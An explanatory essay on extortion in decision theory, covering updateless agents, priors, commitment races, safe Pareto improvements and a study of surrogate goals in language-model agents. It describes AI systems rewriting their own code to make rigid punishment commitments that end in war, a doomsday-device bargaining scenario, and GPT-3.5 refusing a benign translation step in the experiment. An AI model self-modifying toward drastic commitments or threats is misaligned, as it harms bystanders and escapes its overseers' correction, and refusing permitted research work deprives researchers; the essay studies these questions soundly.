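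Suppose somebody offers to burn the agent's letters, including any blackmail, before the agent reads them. The perfect blackmailer would then foresee that the agent won't pay, and would leave it alone. A CDT agent should be willing to pay up to $1,000 for this service, because it would pay the blackmailer if it read the letter. An updateless agent doesn't need the service, because it can read the letter and still refuse to pay.

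The agent can also let evidence change its answer. Suppose its prior gives even odds to two possibilities: one blackmailer in a million is indiscriminate, or one in a hundred is. The forecasters err with 0.09% of refusers, as before, and a reliable survey will reveal the true share before any letter comes. With the stakes of mechanical blackmail, the policies compare as follows:

- Always pay: $1,000
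- Always refuse: about $5,900
- Refuse if the survey finds one in a million, pay if it finds one in a hundred: about $950

The best policy uses the survey, so an agent following it learns from the survey in every ordinary sense, although it never replaces its prior. The letter is different because the sender decides whether to send it based on how the agent would respond.

Soto accepted Yudkowsky's correction and said that the talk of fear had been a caricature. But he held that the problem remains, because the agent must still use its prior to decide which information its later acts may depend on. If it allows too little, it can't respond to the world it turns out to be in, and if it allows too much, others can steer it. It can't learn everything first and then choose what to use, because that choice would depend on everything it had learned. The right choice also depends on what it believes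 about the people it might meet. Yudkowsky's reply shows that an updateless agent can learn, but it leaves open whether a given agent's prior will let it learn the right things.

### Which prior

This problem is easy to miss in thought experiments, because they give the agent a prior that matches the case. Demski's *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024) points out that this assumes a lot. A real agent starts out knowing very little, and becomes confident that it faces a certain kind of blackmailer only after years of learning about the world. To learn this, it has to start with a broad prior that gives some probability to many odd possibilities, and an updateless agent never stops giving them weight.

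Demski's example is Lizard World, where lizards reward agents that would behave updatefully everywhere else. To adapt this to extortion, suppose the agent's prior gives Lizard World one chance in a million, and the lizards there pay $2 billion to anyone who would give in to blackmail on Earth. This adds $2,000 to the expected value of paying, while refusing a perfect blackmailer saves only $1,000. So the agent pays, and it would still pay after fifty years on Earth without seeing a lizard. One can defend this as the best policy according to the prior, but Demski answers that a reason according to the prior isn't always a good reason.

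One way to avoid this is to update the prior slowly. Under a condition that Demski calls *Eventual Learning*, an agent at time *t* chooses the policy that is best by the beliefs it held at some earlier time *f*(*t*). Because *f*(*t*) grows without limit, any fact the agent learns eventually becomes part of the prior. The condition also limits how long the agent pays in a version of counterfactual mugging where Omega returns every week, forever, to ask for another $100 based on the same coin toss. A standard UDT agent pays every time, while an agent that satisfies Eventual Learning stops paying once its prior includes how the coin landed.

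Under Eventual Learning, whether an agent gives in to extortion can depend on the deadline. Suppose the agent's prior lags a year behind its beliefs. If a blackmailer gives it 24 hours to pay, it refuses, because its prior predates the threat. With a two-year deadline, the threat becomes part of its prior after a year, and the agent then pays. A blackmailer who understands this will set a longer deadline. Demski presents Eventual Learning mainly to show how easily UDT can fail to learn, and does not endorse it as a requirement of rationality.

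*In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* also describes a suggestion from Scott Garrabrant and another researcher that the agent treat its hypotheses as parties to a negotiation. A hypothesis like Lizard World, which requires the agent to change its behaviour everywhere else, might then count as too greedy and lose influence. Nobody had worked out the details when Demski wrote. The suggestion would also be tricky to apply to blackmail, because the possibility that the blackmailer judges the agent correctly requires the same kind of change, with the agent giving up $999,000 in the case where she errs.

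A defender of a fixed prior can object that an agent whose prior changes has a reason to rewrite itself to keep its prior fixed. Demski answered in 2024 that nobody had proved that UDT agents would keep using UDT, and that one with a very broad prior would probably want to change. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches results on when agents that maximize expected utility, including several kinds of UDT agent, preserve their properties over time. These results hold only under certain conditions, so they don't show that an agent should keep whatever prior it has.

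Nobody is born updateless, so a person who becomes updateless has to choose which prior to use. DiGiovanni thinks they should use the one they have when they make the decision. In the comments on *In defense of anthropically updating EDT*, Wei Dai asks why they shouldn't use an earlier one. If they had known about updatelessness at fifteen, they would have made the same resolution with the prior they had then. Wei Dai argues that they failed to do so only by accident, and could correct this by acting as though they had. DiGiovanni replies that the failure would be a mistake only from the fifteen-year-old's point of view, which the person no longer holds. Another commenter asks whether anyone would want their ten-year-old self to have that much power over them.

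For a single blackmail letter, the choice of prior matters less than this exchange suggests. A teenager's prior and an adult's usually lead to the same policy if both anticipate the evidence the adult later gathers, as with the survey. The most important factor is whether the prior is older than the letter, as with Meacham's initial probabilities. Under DiGiovanni's rule, someone who becomes updateless after reading the letter will therefore pay.

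### Threats the agent had never considered

The two priors also differ if the adult meets a possibility that never occurred to the teenager. An agent can't have a policy for something it has never thought of. Macé, Clifton and Kollin, in *Open-minded updatelessness* (2023), propose a solution and illustrate it with a game of chicken. One driver, a predictor, moves first. The other sees whether he dares or swerves, and then chooses. She loses 10 in a crash, 1 if she gives way, and nothing if she dares while he swerves. A normal predictor dares only if he foresees that she will give way, while a "crazy" one always dares.

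The crazy predictor is an indiscriminate threatener. If *p* is the agent's prior probability of facing one, a policy of daring has an expected loss of 10*p* and a policy of giving way has an expected loss of 1, so she should dare whenever *p* is below 10%. Suppose *p* is 5% and she sees the predictor dare. A normal predictor would have swerved, so she now knows for certain that this one is crazy, but because she is updateless, she keeps to her policy of daring and crashes.

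Now suppose that the driver had never thought of crazy predictors. She planned to dare, and the possibility occurs to her only after she sees the predictor dare. A *closed-minded* agent keeps to its original plan. An *open-minded* agent asks what prior it should have had at the start if it had known of the possibility, and follows the policy that is best by that prior. This differs from updating on what it has seen. If the driver decides that she should have given crazy predictors a probability of 5%, she still dares, even though she is now sure that she has met one. If she decides on 50%, because she has no reason to favor either kind, she gives way.

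In the second case, a normal predictor can exploit her. He dares because he knows this will make her think of crazy predictors and give way. She loses 1, where a closed-minded driver would have lost nothing. Macé and colleagues describe a variant that changes its policy only when nobody could exploit the change, but that driver crashes into real crazy predictors more often than her revised prior justifies. They show that no version can both always avoid exploitation and always follow the policy that is best by the revised prior. They prefer the version that is sometimes exploitable.

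A blackmailer could try the same trick by adding a line to her letter saying that some people send such letters to everyone. If the target had never considered this, it has to decide how common it should have thought such people were. In mechanical blackmail, it should pay if the answer is more than one in a thousand, even if this blackmailer forecasts its response. If there really are that many indiscriminate blackmailers, the target's earlier plan to refuse was a mistake, and the target was right to change it after reading the letter, even though this looks like exploitation. But the target may overreact to a possibility because somebody has just pointed it out.

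The proposal therefore depends on how the agent should choose its revised prior, which Macé and colleagues leave open. One well-known principle, *reverse Bayesianism*, is that the relative probabilities of the old possibilities should stay the same when new ones are added. Critics point out that discovering a new possibility can be evidence about the old ones. Philosophers study a related problem under the name open-minded Bayesianism. *On the truth-convergence of open-minded Bayesianism* (Sterkenburg and de Heide, 2021) examines whether an agent that keeps adding hypotheses still converges on the truth.

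The idea has broadened since 2023. A comment on *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* explains that the original proposal also allowed an agent to revise its prior after reflecting on how one should set priors. LessWrong's *Open-Minded Updatelessness*, which Demski last edited in May 2026, applies the name to theories that allow some changes in probabilities without fully updating on evidence. It also lists Demski's November 2025 post "Geometric UDT".

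### Facts the agent can work out for itself

An agent can also learn things by thinking. One reader of Soto's essay suggested that the agent should update on the results of computations, but not on observations. It would accept that 4 isn't prime and that a digit of pi is even, but it would still choose its policy as if it had not seen how a coin landed or whether a letter had come. The reader argued that such an agent would never have a reason to avoid thinking clearly and would still handle the predictors people are likely to meet. It would refuse to pay Omega when the "coin" is a digit of pi, but the reader was willing to accept that.

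Soto doubted that the boundary is sharp. The philosopher W. V. Quine argued that no clean line separates truths of logic from truths about the world. The proposal's defenders can reply that an agent needs only a workable line, and that it has one if it can tell its inputs from its own calculations. The two kinds of truth also seem to differ in a real way, since an agent with unlimited computing power would have no uncertainty about the digits of pi but would still have to look to see whether a letter had come.

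Extortion raises a worse problem for the proposal, because a forecast can be a computation. Suppose the agent has a copy of the blackmailer's forecasting program and works out that it will output "pays". Because the agent updates on computations, it now takes her forecast as given, as an updateful agent does after the letter arrives. It therefore decides to pay, though it has not seen a letter, and the forecast is correct. A forecast of "refuses" would also have been correct, because the agent would have worked that out instead and never have had to pay. If either forecast would turn out correct, the blackmailer can pick the one she prefers. This agent does have a reason to avoid thinking about her program until it has settled its policy.

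Replying on LessWrong to a critic who wanted to treat the letter as settled, a defender of refusal argued that if an agent takes as given a fact that depends on its own choice, others can find out which fact it is and arrange a self-confirming outcome that suits them. The defender conceded that UDT may fail in the end for a similar reason, since an agent may have to treat *some* things as part of its "logical past", fixed before it decides, but the blackmail letter seemed to the defender a bad candidate. That is plausible if the forecaster reasons about the agent's present policy, but if she relies on an old record, her forecast is settled before the agent decides.

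An agent that is updateless about logic also gives weight to impossible worlds, such as one in which a digit of pi is different. According to comments on *Stop doing decision theory without metaphysics*, an appendix to Soto's 2023 draft report *Logically Updateless Decision-Making* explains why treating these worlds as real alternatives seems incoherent.

### The case for updating on everything

DiGiovanni avoids these questions by having the agent use everything it knows to choose among the acts open to it. If it can commit to a policy before the threat, it should, and it should then keep the commitment because it can no longer pay. DiGiovanni holds that an agent that never made a commitment has no reason to act as though it had, and that the branch in which the blackmailer judged it correctly doesn't exist.

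The standard objection is that agents who reason this way can accept bets that guarantee a loss. In one example, researchers toss a coin on Sunday and put a woman to sleep. On heads they wake her once, on Monday. On tails they wake her on Monday and Tuesday, and she can't remember the first waking. On Sunday they offer a bet that wins her $15 on heads and loses her $15 on tails. At each waking they offer a bet that loses her $20 on heads and wins her $5 on tails. They add a few cents to each bet to make it attractive. If she follows EDT and updates anthropically, then on waking she thinks tails is twice as likely as heads, and she expects that if she accepts now she will accept at every waking. She therefore takes all the bets and loses about $5 however the coin lands.

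DiGiovanni answers that on Sunday, if she had the chance, she would commit to taking only the first bet. If she had no such chance, then when she wakes up she faces only the second bet, which is good by her current beliefs. Taking both bets guarantees a loss, but she never chooses both at any one time. DiGiovanni cites the philosopher Brian Hedden, who defends "time-slice rationality". Several people can each act rationally and still produce a result that is bad for all of them, and Hedden thinks the same is true of a person's earlier and later selves.

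This is a consistent defence of paying after the letter arrives. It treats the blackmailed agent's Monday and Tuesday selves as two parties, neither of which did anything wrong. But the blackmailer profits from their failure to coordinate, so an agent that accepts this view should look for ways to commit itself before it meets a blackmailer. DiGiovanni also admits that argument can't show someone to be mistaken if they take it as a basic principle that choices should be best ex ante.

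Wei Dai argues that agents that can rewrite themselves will often choose to stop updating, so most of the agents that ever exist may be updateless, and it would be odd if nearly all of them were wrong about rationality. DiGiovanni replies that their predecessors bound them to be updateless and nobody has bound him, so it isn't surprising that different choices are best for him. In another discussion, he adds that agents benefit when others can see their character and treat them well because of it. An agent doesn't get this benefit from refusing if nobody could have seen that it would refuse. This reply is strong when the blackmailer never examined the agent, but an updateless agent would also pay her if her threat didn't depend on its policy. The two sides disagree about a blackmailer who examined the agent and misjudged it.

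### Whether the answer depends on a free choice

Soto concluded that decision theory leaves open what the agent should update on. An agent could update on everything or on nothing, and countless theories in between update on some kinds of information but not others. Which theory is best depends on the agent's beliefs about whom it will meet, and Soto saw no neutral standard for choosing.

One objection is that an updateless agent can adopt any updateful policy that seems worthwhile, so it should do at least as well as an updateful agent. Soto replied that this is true only as judged by the agent's prior, which may be badly wrong. Defenders of open-minded updatelessness object more modestly that an agent can include in its revised prior any specific way it knows of in which keeping to its policy could hurt it. If it knows of none, it would be arbitrary to assume that keeping to the policy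 does more harm than good. Soto allowed that the problem might nearly disappear in practice, because agents with roughly human knowledge may be able to tell which kinds of learning are safe.

The mechanical blackmail problem supports that last suggestion. An agent can safely update on crime surveys, on arithmetic that has nothing to do with the blackmailer, and on anything else that would be the same whether it paid or refused. It has to be careful only with the letter and the blackmailer's forecast. It is much less clear what the agent can safely update on when it can't tell whether a piece of evidence depended on its policy, for example when the only survey of blackmailers comes from someone who might be a blackmailer.

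The agent could also care about other branches but give them less than their full weight. Wei Dai, who has raised this possibility, imagines Omega asking for $100 when it would have paid only $101 in the other branch. A fully updateless agent pays, but an agent that gives the other branch even 2% less weight than its own doesn't. He also suggests that a person's concern for others might stay updateless while their concern for themselves updates on what they observe.

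Such an agent would refuse if a forecaster threatened to burn down a hospital, since the patients matter to it equally in every branch. It would pay if she threatened to ruin the agent itself, because the only version of itself it cares about is the one that received the letter. A blackmailer who understood this would threaten the agent rather than the hospital.

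## Threateners who also refuse to update

So far the blackmailer has threatened a target only if she predicts it will pay. But a threatener can also choose the policy that is best by her prior, without updating on what she learns about a target. If most targets would give in to someone who threatens everyone, that policy may be to threaten everyone, and to carry out the threat even after learning that a particular target won't pay.

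A threatener who also refuses to update deliberately ignores her target's policy, because she expects targets to adapt to her. In the earlier calculations, by contrast, the indiscriminate threateners were a fixed share of the population.

### When neither side adapts

Suppose the stakes are the same as in the stock-market case: the researcher demands $100 million, and an attack costs each side $150 million. Each side can adapt to what it learns about the other's policy or ignore it. A researcher who adapts will attack only targets that would pay, while one who ignores the target's policy will attack regardless. A target that adapts will pay a researcher who would attack regardless, while one that ignores his policy will always refuse.

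If both are willing to adapt, the outcome depends on who settles on a policy first. Suppose each is equally likely to do so. Half the time the researcher gets paid, and half the time there is no attack. The average results in millions of dollars, with the target's first, are:

| | Researcher adapts | Researcher attacks regardless |
|---|---|---|
| Target adapts | −50, +50 | −100, +100 |
| Target always refuses | 0, 0 | −150, −150 |

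The threatener and the target are playing a game of chicken in which each chooses a policy instead of whether to swerve. Each does better by ignoring the other's policy if the other adapts, and both do worst if neither adapts.

How confident a party must be before it ignores the other depends on the stakes. The same calculation for the three running examples gives these limits:

| Case | Threatener should ignore targets' policies if the share of targets that adapt is above | Target should always refuse if the share of threateners who adapt is above |
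|---|---|---|
| Mechanical blackmail | 99.95% | 99.95% |
| Stock-market case | 75% | 50% |
| Alice and Bob | 50% | 94.7% |

The stock-market stakes favor the target, which can justify being stubborn with weaker evidence than the researcher needs. Alice's scheme favors Alice, because pressing the button costs her only $500. In mechanical blackmail, neither party should ignore the other unless that party is almost certain the other will adapt.

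Both parties' estimates can be above their limits. Suppose the researcher believes that 80% of targets adapt, and the target believes that 60% of researchers adapt. The researcher attacks, the target refuses, and each loses $150 million, although each chose the best policy according to its own prior.

### The symmetry argument

In *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (2023), DiGiovanni examines the popular proposal that an agent in such a conflict should commit to a fair demand and reject unfair ones in proportion to how unfair they are. This works if the other party chooses its best response to that policy. But the agent doesn't choose its own policy as a best response to the other party's, because it doesn't want to be exploited, and DiGiovanni sees no reason for it to be confident that the other party won't reason the same way.

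If the threatener and its target are both updateless, neither lets its demand depend on what the other has demanded. They are then like two drivers in a game of Chicken who choose simultaneously. The more probability a driver's prior gives to the other swerving, the more reason that driver has to drive on, and the two priors may differ.

One reader suggested that an agent might read the other party's source code, see that the other party would reject a high demand, and lower its own demand. DiGiovanni replied that the party making the high demand can use the same argument, since its code also shows that it won't back down. Adding a clause to the commitment that allows for backing down doesn't help much either. In an April 2026 agenda, the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies conflict between AI systems, considers two systems that each demand 60% of a resource. Each could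 promise to give way if the other's commitment turns out to be incompatible, but others could exploit that promise by demanding more, so each has a reason to leave it out.

A threatener that runs the same decision function as its FDT target won't necessarily refrain from extortion. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, both twins prefer joint cooperation to joint defection, but a threatener and its target want different outcomes. Two copies of one algorithm that don't yet know which of them will be the threatener do have a reason to adopt a policy against extortion, since a payment only moves money between them and a failed threat hurts both. A copy that already knows from its prior that it is the stronger party lacks this reason.

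Real parties are also unlikely to be copies of each other. DiGiovanni points out that agents who follow the same decision theory may notice different evidence, or may model a problem or approximate the theory differently. They may not converge on the same way of bargaining either, because the most effective way depends on whom each has dealt with.

DiGiovanni still expects capable agents to avoid catastrophic conflict in most cases, partly because more parties will accept a fair demand than an extreme one. But being updateless doesn't determine which side gives way, so an agent that wants to rely on refusal needs some further reason to expect threateners to adapt to it.

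### Why Yudkowsky and Soares expect threats to fail

Yudkowsky thinks that committing early gains nothing against a sensible opponent. Suppose two players can share $10 if they agree on a split, and one of them has irrevocably demanded $6. In the other player's place, Yudkowsky, who considers $5 fair, would accept with a probability slightly below five sixths. The demand then earns slightly less than $5 on average, however early it was made. This is the randomized policy described earlier for chicken.

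Soares argues for refusing even a threatener who really can't adapt, because making an exception would give others a reason to make themselves equally rigid and hide that they had done so. The agent therefore has to consider everyone the exception would attract. He also argues that a threatener can influence the agent only by being willing to carry out the threat while knowing that this achieves nothing. Someone who justifies the threat on the grounds that it might work doesn't meet that condition.

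This is a good reason to distrust apparent rigidity, but it depends on which parties the agent expects to meet. Soares accepts that an agent like this would give in if enough of them were rigid for reasons unrelated to what targets do. His fairly strong guess is that they aren't. A threatener can also reason as he does and refuse to make exceptions for stubborn targets, so as not to encourage stubbornness.

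The target has one advantage, which is that the threatener can avoid a conflict without losing anything by making no threat, whereas the target can avoid one only by meeting the demand. A threatener who would lose a lot by carrying out threats therefore has good reason not to make them.

### Whose baseline counts

Yudkowsky's calculation uses $5 as the fair share. If the other player sincerely thinks $6 is fair, perhaps because she worked harder, the two players will fail to agree about one time in six and waste $1.67 on average. If she thinks $9 is fair, they will fail about four times in nine. The policy keeps the loss small only when the players have similar ideas of fairness.

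A threatener and its target may disagree about whether there is anything to divide. One online commenter imagined a silk merchant who meets a series of highwaymen, each of whom threatens to burn the silk unless the merchant agrees to a split. If the baseline is what happens when they fail to agree, the silk burns, so half each looks like an even division of what they save. If the baseline is what would have happened without the highwayman, he is owed nothing. A merchant who accepts the first baseline and gives up half his remaining silk to each of four highwaymen arrives with a sixteenth of it.

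Under the definition of extortion used here, the highwayman is extorting the merchant, because he would not burn the silk except to get paid. A target that threatens to ruin anyone who makes demands of it can also meet this definition, even if it calls the threat deterrence, because it is making its own demand and backing it with a harm it would not otherwise choose. Plain refusal is easier to defend as a policy for everyone because it adds no new threat.

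A threatener might also change her own preferences so that she wants to do the harm for its own sake. Her demand is then a warning, judged by her present preferences. Defenders of refusal reply that the target should ask why she changed, and treat the demand as a threat if she did it to get paid. That seems right, but the target would have to know her history, which she has good reason to conceal. Yudkowsky and Soares's view therefore assumes an agreed baseline, or at least that the target can find out what the threatener would have wanted if nobody had been likely to pay. The mechanical blackmail case provides this information by stipulation.

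### Commitment races

*The "Commitment Races" problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) describes what happens when parties compete to be the one that others adapt to. It concerns "consequentialists", meaning here agents that consider only the consequences of their available acts and disregard how those options arose. Such agents threaten others when they expect to profit, and they give in to credible threats unless their reputation is at stake. Each therefore wants to commit first, as in chicken, where the first driver to throw out the steering wheel wins.

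"First" here refers to the order in which the parties learn about each other, which can differ from the order of events in time. Suppose the blackmailer works out on Monday that the target will commit on Tuesday to refusing, and so decides not to threaten it. The target committed after the blackmailer decided, but it was first in Kokotajlo's sense, because the blackmailer learned the target's policy before settling on her own. An agent gives way to whatever commitments it already knows about when it chooses.

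An agent in this position has an incentive to commit before it learns much. Thinking longer would improve its commitment, but the agent might also work out what the others have committed to, and then it would have to give in. Kokotajlo describes becoming updateless as making a great many commitments at once, so an agent that does it early may commit itself to responses in situations it hardly understands.

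Two parties can end up in a disastrous fight even if neither meant to exploit the other. In Kokotajlo's example, two AI systems think about game theory and then modify themselves to punish bullies severely. One defines bullying as demanding more than you would get under the Nash bargaining solution, which maximizes the product of the parties' gains. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each party the same fraction of the most it could have received. When they meet years later, their commitments force them into a war.

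The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions can easily conflict. Suppose A and B are dividing $100, and B has no use for more than $50. The Nash solution gives each of them $50. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives A about $67 and B about $33, so each gets two thirds of the most it could use. If A insists on $67 and B on $50, each can honestly say that it is resisting extortion, even though their demands add up to $117.

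Kokotajlo argues that intelligent agents may fail to avoid this even if they see it coming. All of them would gain if everyone thought longer before committing, but each gains by committing a little sooner than the rest. He adds that AI systems may find it easier than people do to make drastic commitments, since they can alter their own code. Kokotajlo himself once resolved to be updateless from then on, and was later glad that he had been unable to commit to anything.

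Open-minded updatelessness, the proposal that an agent revise its prior when it discovers a new possibility, removes some of the danger. If A had never heard of the Nash solution when it made its commitment, it could later ask what it would have committed to had it known. DiGiovanni accepts that this can correct commitments made in ignorance. The proposal doesn't help if A already knew about the Nash solution and expected B to give way.

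Wei Dai has worked on the problem on and off since 2009 and regards it as a fundamental challenge to decision theory. He doesn't know how to generalize Yudkowsky's answer about the $10 into a decision theory, even an informal one. Yudkowsky agreed there is a structural problem he can't resolve, and said he had been describing properties a solution should have. This concession is significant because the case for refusing a rigid threatener relies on such a solution.

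In later discussion, Kokotajlo was fairly optimistic that advanced AI systems would handle the problem at least as well as people do. Someone has a strong incentive to make aggressive commitments only if they expect others to yield. If many parties have defenses against exploitation, aggression mostly leads to damaging fights. The limits calculated above show the same effect.

### Whether more capable agents could avoid the race

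*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) argues that the time pressure to commit is largely imaginary. (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence.) An agent has to commit before it simulates the other party and reads that party's commitment, and before its own deliberations become too long for others to simulate. Until then, it can keep thinking. Each side can therefore work out carefully what the other is likely to accept, and commit before looking at the other's commitment.

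The essay also proposes a rule that keeps small misjudgments cheap. Suppose each side commits to receiving 51% of a pie. Each then destroys whatever the other takes above 49%, plus half a percentage point for every point by which its own share falls short of 51%. They begin with 50% each. If *x* is the share each finally keeps, then:

*x* = 49 − ½ × (51 − *x*), so *x* = 47

Together they lose 6% of the pie. The extra punishment discourages gambling, because without it a party could demand 70% at no risk, since it would still keep 49% if the other side turned out to be firm.

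Under this rule, both sides lose much more when their demands are further apart. If both commit to 60% and punish each other in the same way, each keeps 20%. If both demand two thirds, neither keeps anything. The proposal therefore requires the parties to predict each other's demands quite well.

Within days of publishing, the essay's author found what might be a fatal flaw. An agent committed to refusing threats could make an exception for a party whose ultimatum is as fixed as one written on a rock, provided that the party became this rigid before learning of the exception. This makes the agent better off when it meets such a party and gives nobody a reason to become one, since anyone influenced by the exception doesn't qualify for it. But if everyone reasons this way, a party that becomes rigid without foreseeing the exception still gets the agent to yield.

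This exception is consistent with updateless reasoning. A party that committed itself without considering what the target would do is an indiscriminate threatener, and an updateless agent pays those, even though the theory is supposed to protect it from threateners.

A commenter on *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* answered that refusal punishes the earlier decision to become a rock. If most of the rocks an agent meets are former schemers who hid their past, the agent should suspect every rock, and schemers would no longer benefit from becoming one. The essay's author thought this might be right, but noted that it works only if the agent's refusal influences parties too simple to simulate the agent. Perhaps those parties can foresee some simpler part of the agent's reasoning. If they can't, their decision doesn't depend on its refusal, and the agent gains nothing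 by punishing them.

Intelligence alone may not solve the problem either. Martín Soto compares it to beating a copy of oneself at Go, which doesn't get easier as one improves because the copy improves too. Smarter agents may get better both at coordinating and at taking a little more than their share.

### Limiting the harm when refusal fails

Two rigid parties can try to limit the damage if they meet. One of Yudkowsky's suggestions is for each to start with the outcome it considers fair, then offer a series of alternatives, each somewhat worse for itself and slightly worse for the other side. They stop when they reach an outcome that both have offered. This outcome wastes some value but is better than a fight, and neither party can gain by starting with a greedier idea of fairness.

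DiGiovanni objects that a party may decline the procedure if it wouldn't much mind a fight and is confident that the other side will back down. If it agrees, the other side will know that the worst outcome is ruled out and may demand more than it would have otherwise.

The Center on Long-Term Risk hopes to reduce this problem with *safe Pareto improvements*, an idea that Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer introduced formally in 2022. A Pareto improvement makes at least one party better off and none worse off. It is "safe" if this holds however the parties were originally going to bargain. Formally, a change *f* to the parties' original strategies *p* qualifies if, for every *p* under consideration, no party does worse under *f*(*p*) than under *p*, and some do better.

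For example, two AI systems are negotiating over the values of a successor. A demands a 50% share. B demands 80% and will trigger a doomsday device if A refuses. Under a safe Pareto improvement, each keeps its original demand, but if the demands are incompatible, both fall back on a struggle for control without the device. They don't have to agree on what is fair.

*Surrogate goals* apply the same idea to threats. The party that might be threatened has an AI agent act for it and gives the agent an extra aim that the party doesn't share, such as preventing people from burning their own money. In a version of mechanical blackmail, the blackmailer could then threaten to burn $1,000,000 of her own money instead of threatening to publish the information. The agent would take this as seriously as the original threat and pay just as often. If it refused, she would lose as much as she would by publishing,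 but the information would not be published.

A surrogate goal would suit a target that intends to refuse, since it removes the $1,000,000 loss that makes refusing so hard to justify. But the blackmailer will switch to the harmless threat only if it works as well as the harmful one. Someone with no AI agent to act for them would therefore have to pay to prevent a bonfire they don't care about, as often as they would have paid under the harmful threat. They would still have the usual problem of keeping to a policy when breaking it would be better for them, but this policy would sometimes require paying.

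Parties may also bargain harder because they know that failing to agree will do them little harm. The Center on Long-Term Risk considers two safeguards. Under *participation independence*, a party makes the same demand whether or not the other side takes part in the scheme. Under *foreknowledge independence*, it makes the demand it would have made had it known in advance that the other side wouldn't take part. A party that demands 60% either way, but would have demanded only 50% had it known the other side wouldn't take part, satisfies participation independence but violates foreknowledge independence. The Center doesn't yet know which safeguard the other side would need.

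The agenda also describes a 2024 result by DiGiovanni and colleagues. They found conditions under which each party would choose to use such a scheme and none would end up worse off than if it had conceded completely. With the stock-market stakes, the target would then lose at most $100 million in a clash, and the researcher would lose nothing. The result assumes, among other things, that each party can verify how the other would have behaved in circumstances that never arose.

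A surrogate goal may work only if the agent adopts it before making other commitments about bargaining. Otherwise, the agent might set its demands knowing that it had nothing to lose. The Center on Long-Term Risk worries that AI systems or their developers could rule out such schemes by accident, for instance with a strict rule against an AI system changing its own values.

### Surrogate goals in language models

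Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, tested whether language models can treat a surrogate threat like an ordinary one. They wrote 101 scenarios with GPT-4's help and corrected them by hand. In one, a fraudulent company threatens to pay to spread damaging rumors about a restaurant unless the owner buys a listing in the company's directory. In the surrogate version, it threatens to burn the same amount of its own money. A third version contains a pointless threat, which the model should ignore.

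The researchers sampled 20 answers per scenario to estimate how often a model gave in. They compared four methods:

- a prompt that explains surrogate goals and asks the model to adopt one;
- fine-tuning, which trains the model further on examples of the desired responses;
- a three-step procedure in which the model detects a surrogate threat, translates it into the ordinary threat, and responds to the translation in a separate context;
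- the same procedure with a model fine-tuned to do the translation.

The test was whether a model gave in to surrogate threats as often as it had given in to ordinary threats before the change. Fine-tuning matched the original behaviour best, with the three-step procedure close behind, and the simple prompt did much worse. The evidence has a gap because GPT-3.5 often refused to translate threats, which left usable three-step answers for only 55 of the 101 scenarios.

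Oesterheld and colleagues also tested models on 1,216 situations in which money might burn but nobody was making a threat. A model with a surrogate goal should behave the same in these situations as it would without one. The three-step procedure changed the probability of acting to save the money by at most about 1 to 5 percentage points, depending on the model. The change was slightly over 5 points for the simple prompt with step-by-step reasoning, about 9 for fine-tuned models, and more than 10 for the simple prompt without step-by-step reasoning. The three-step procedure therefore looks like the best of the four overall. The models tested included GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, which are now several generations old.

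These experiments do not test updateless refusal. In every scenario the threat has already been made, and no threatener predicts the model's answer before deciding whether to threaten it, so a policy of refusing can't prevent any threats. In preliminary trials, some models seemed inclined never to give in. The researchers rewrote the prompt to make the answers more varied, because a model that never gives in treats ordinary and surrogate threats alike even if it has not adopted a surrogate goal.
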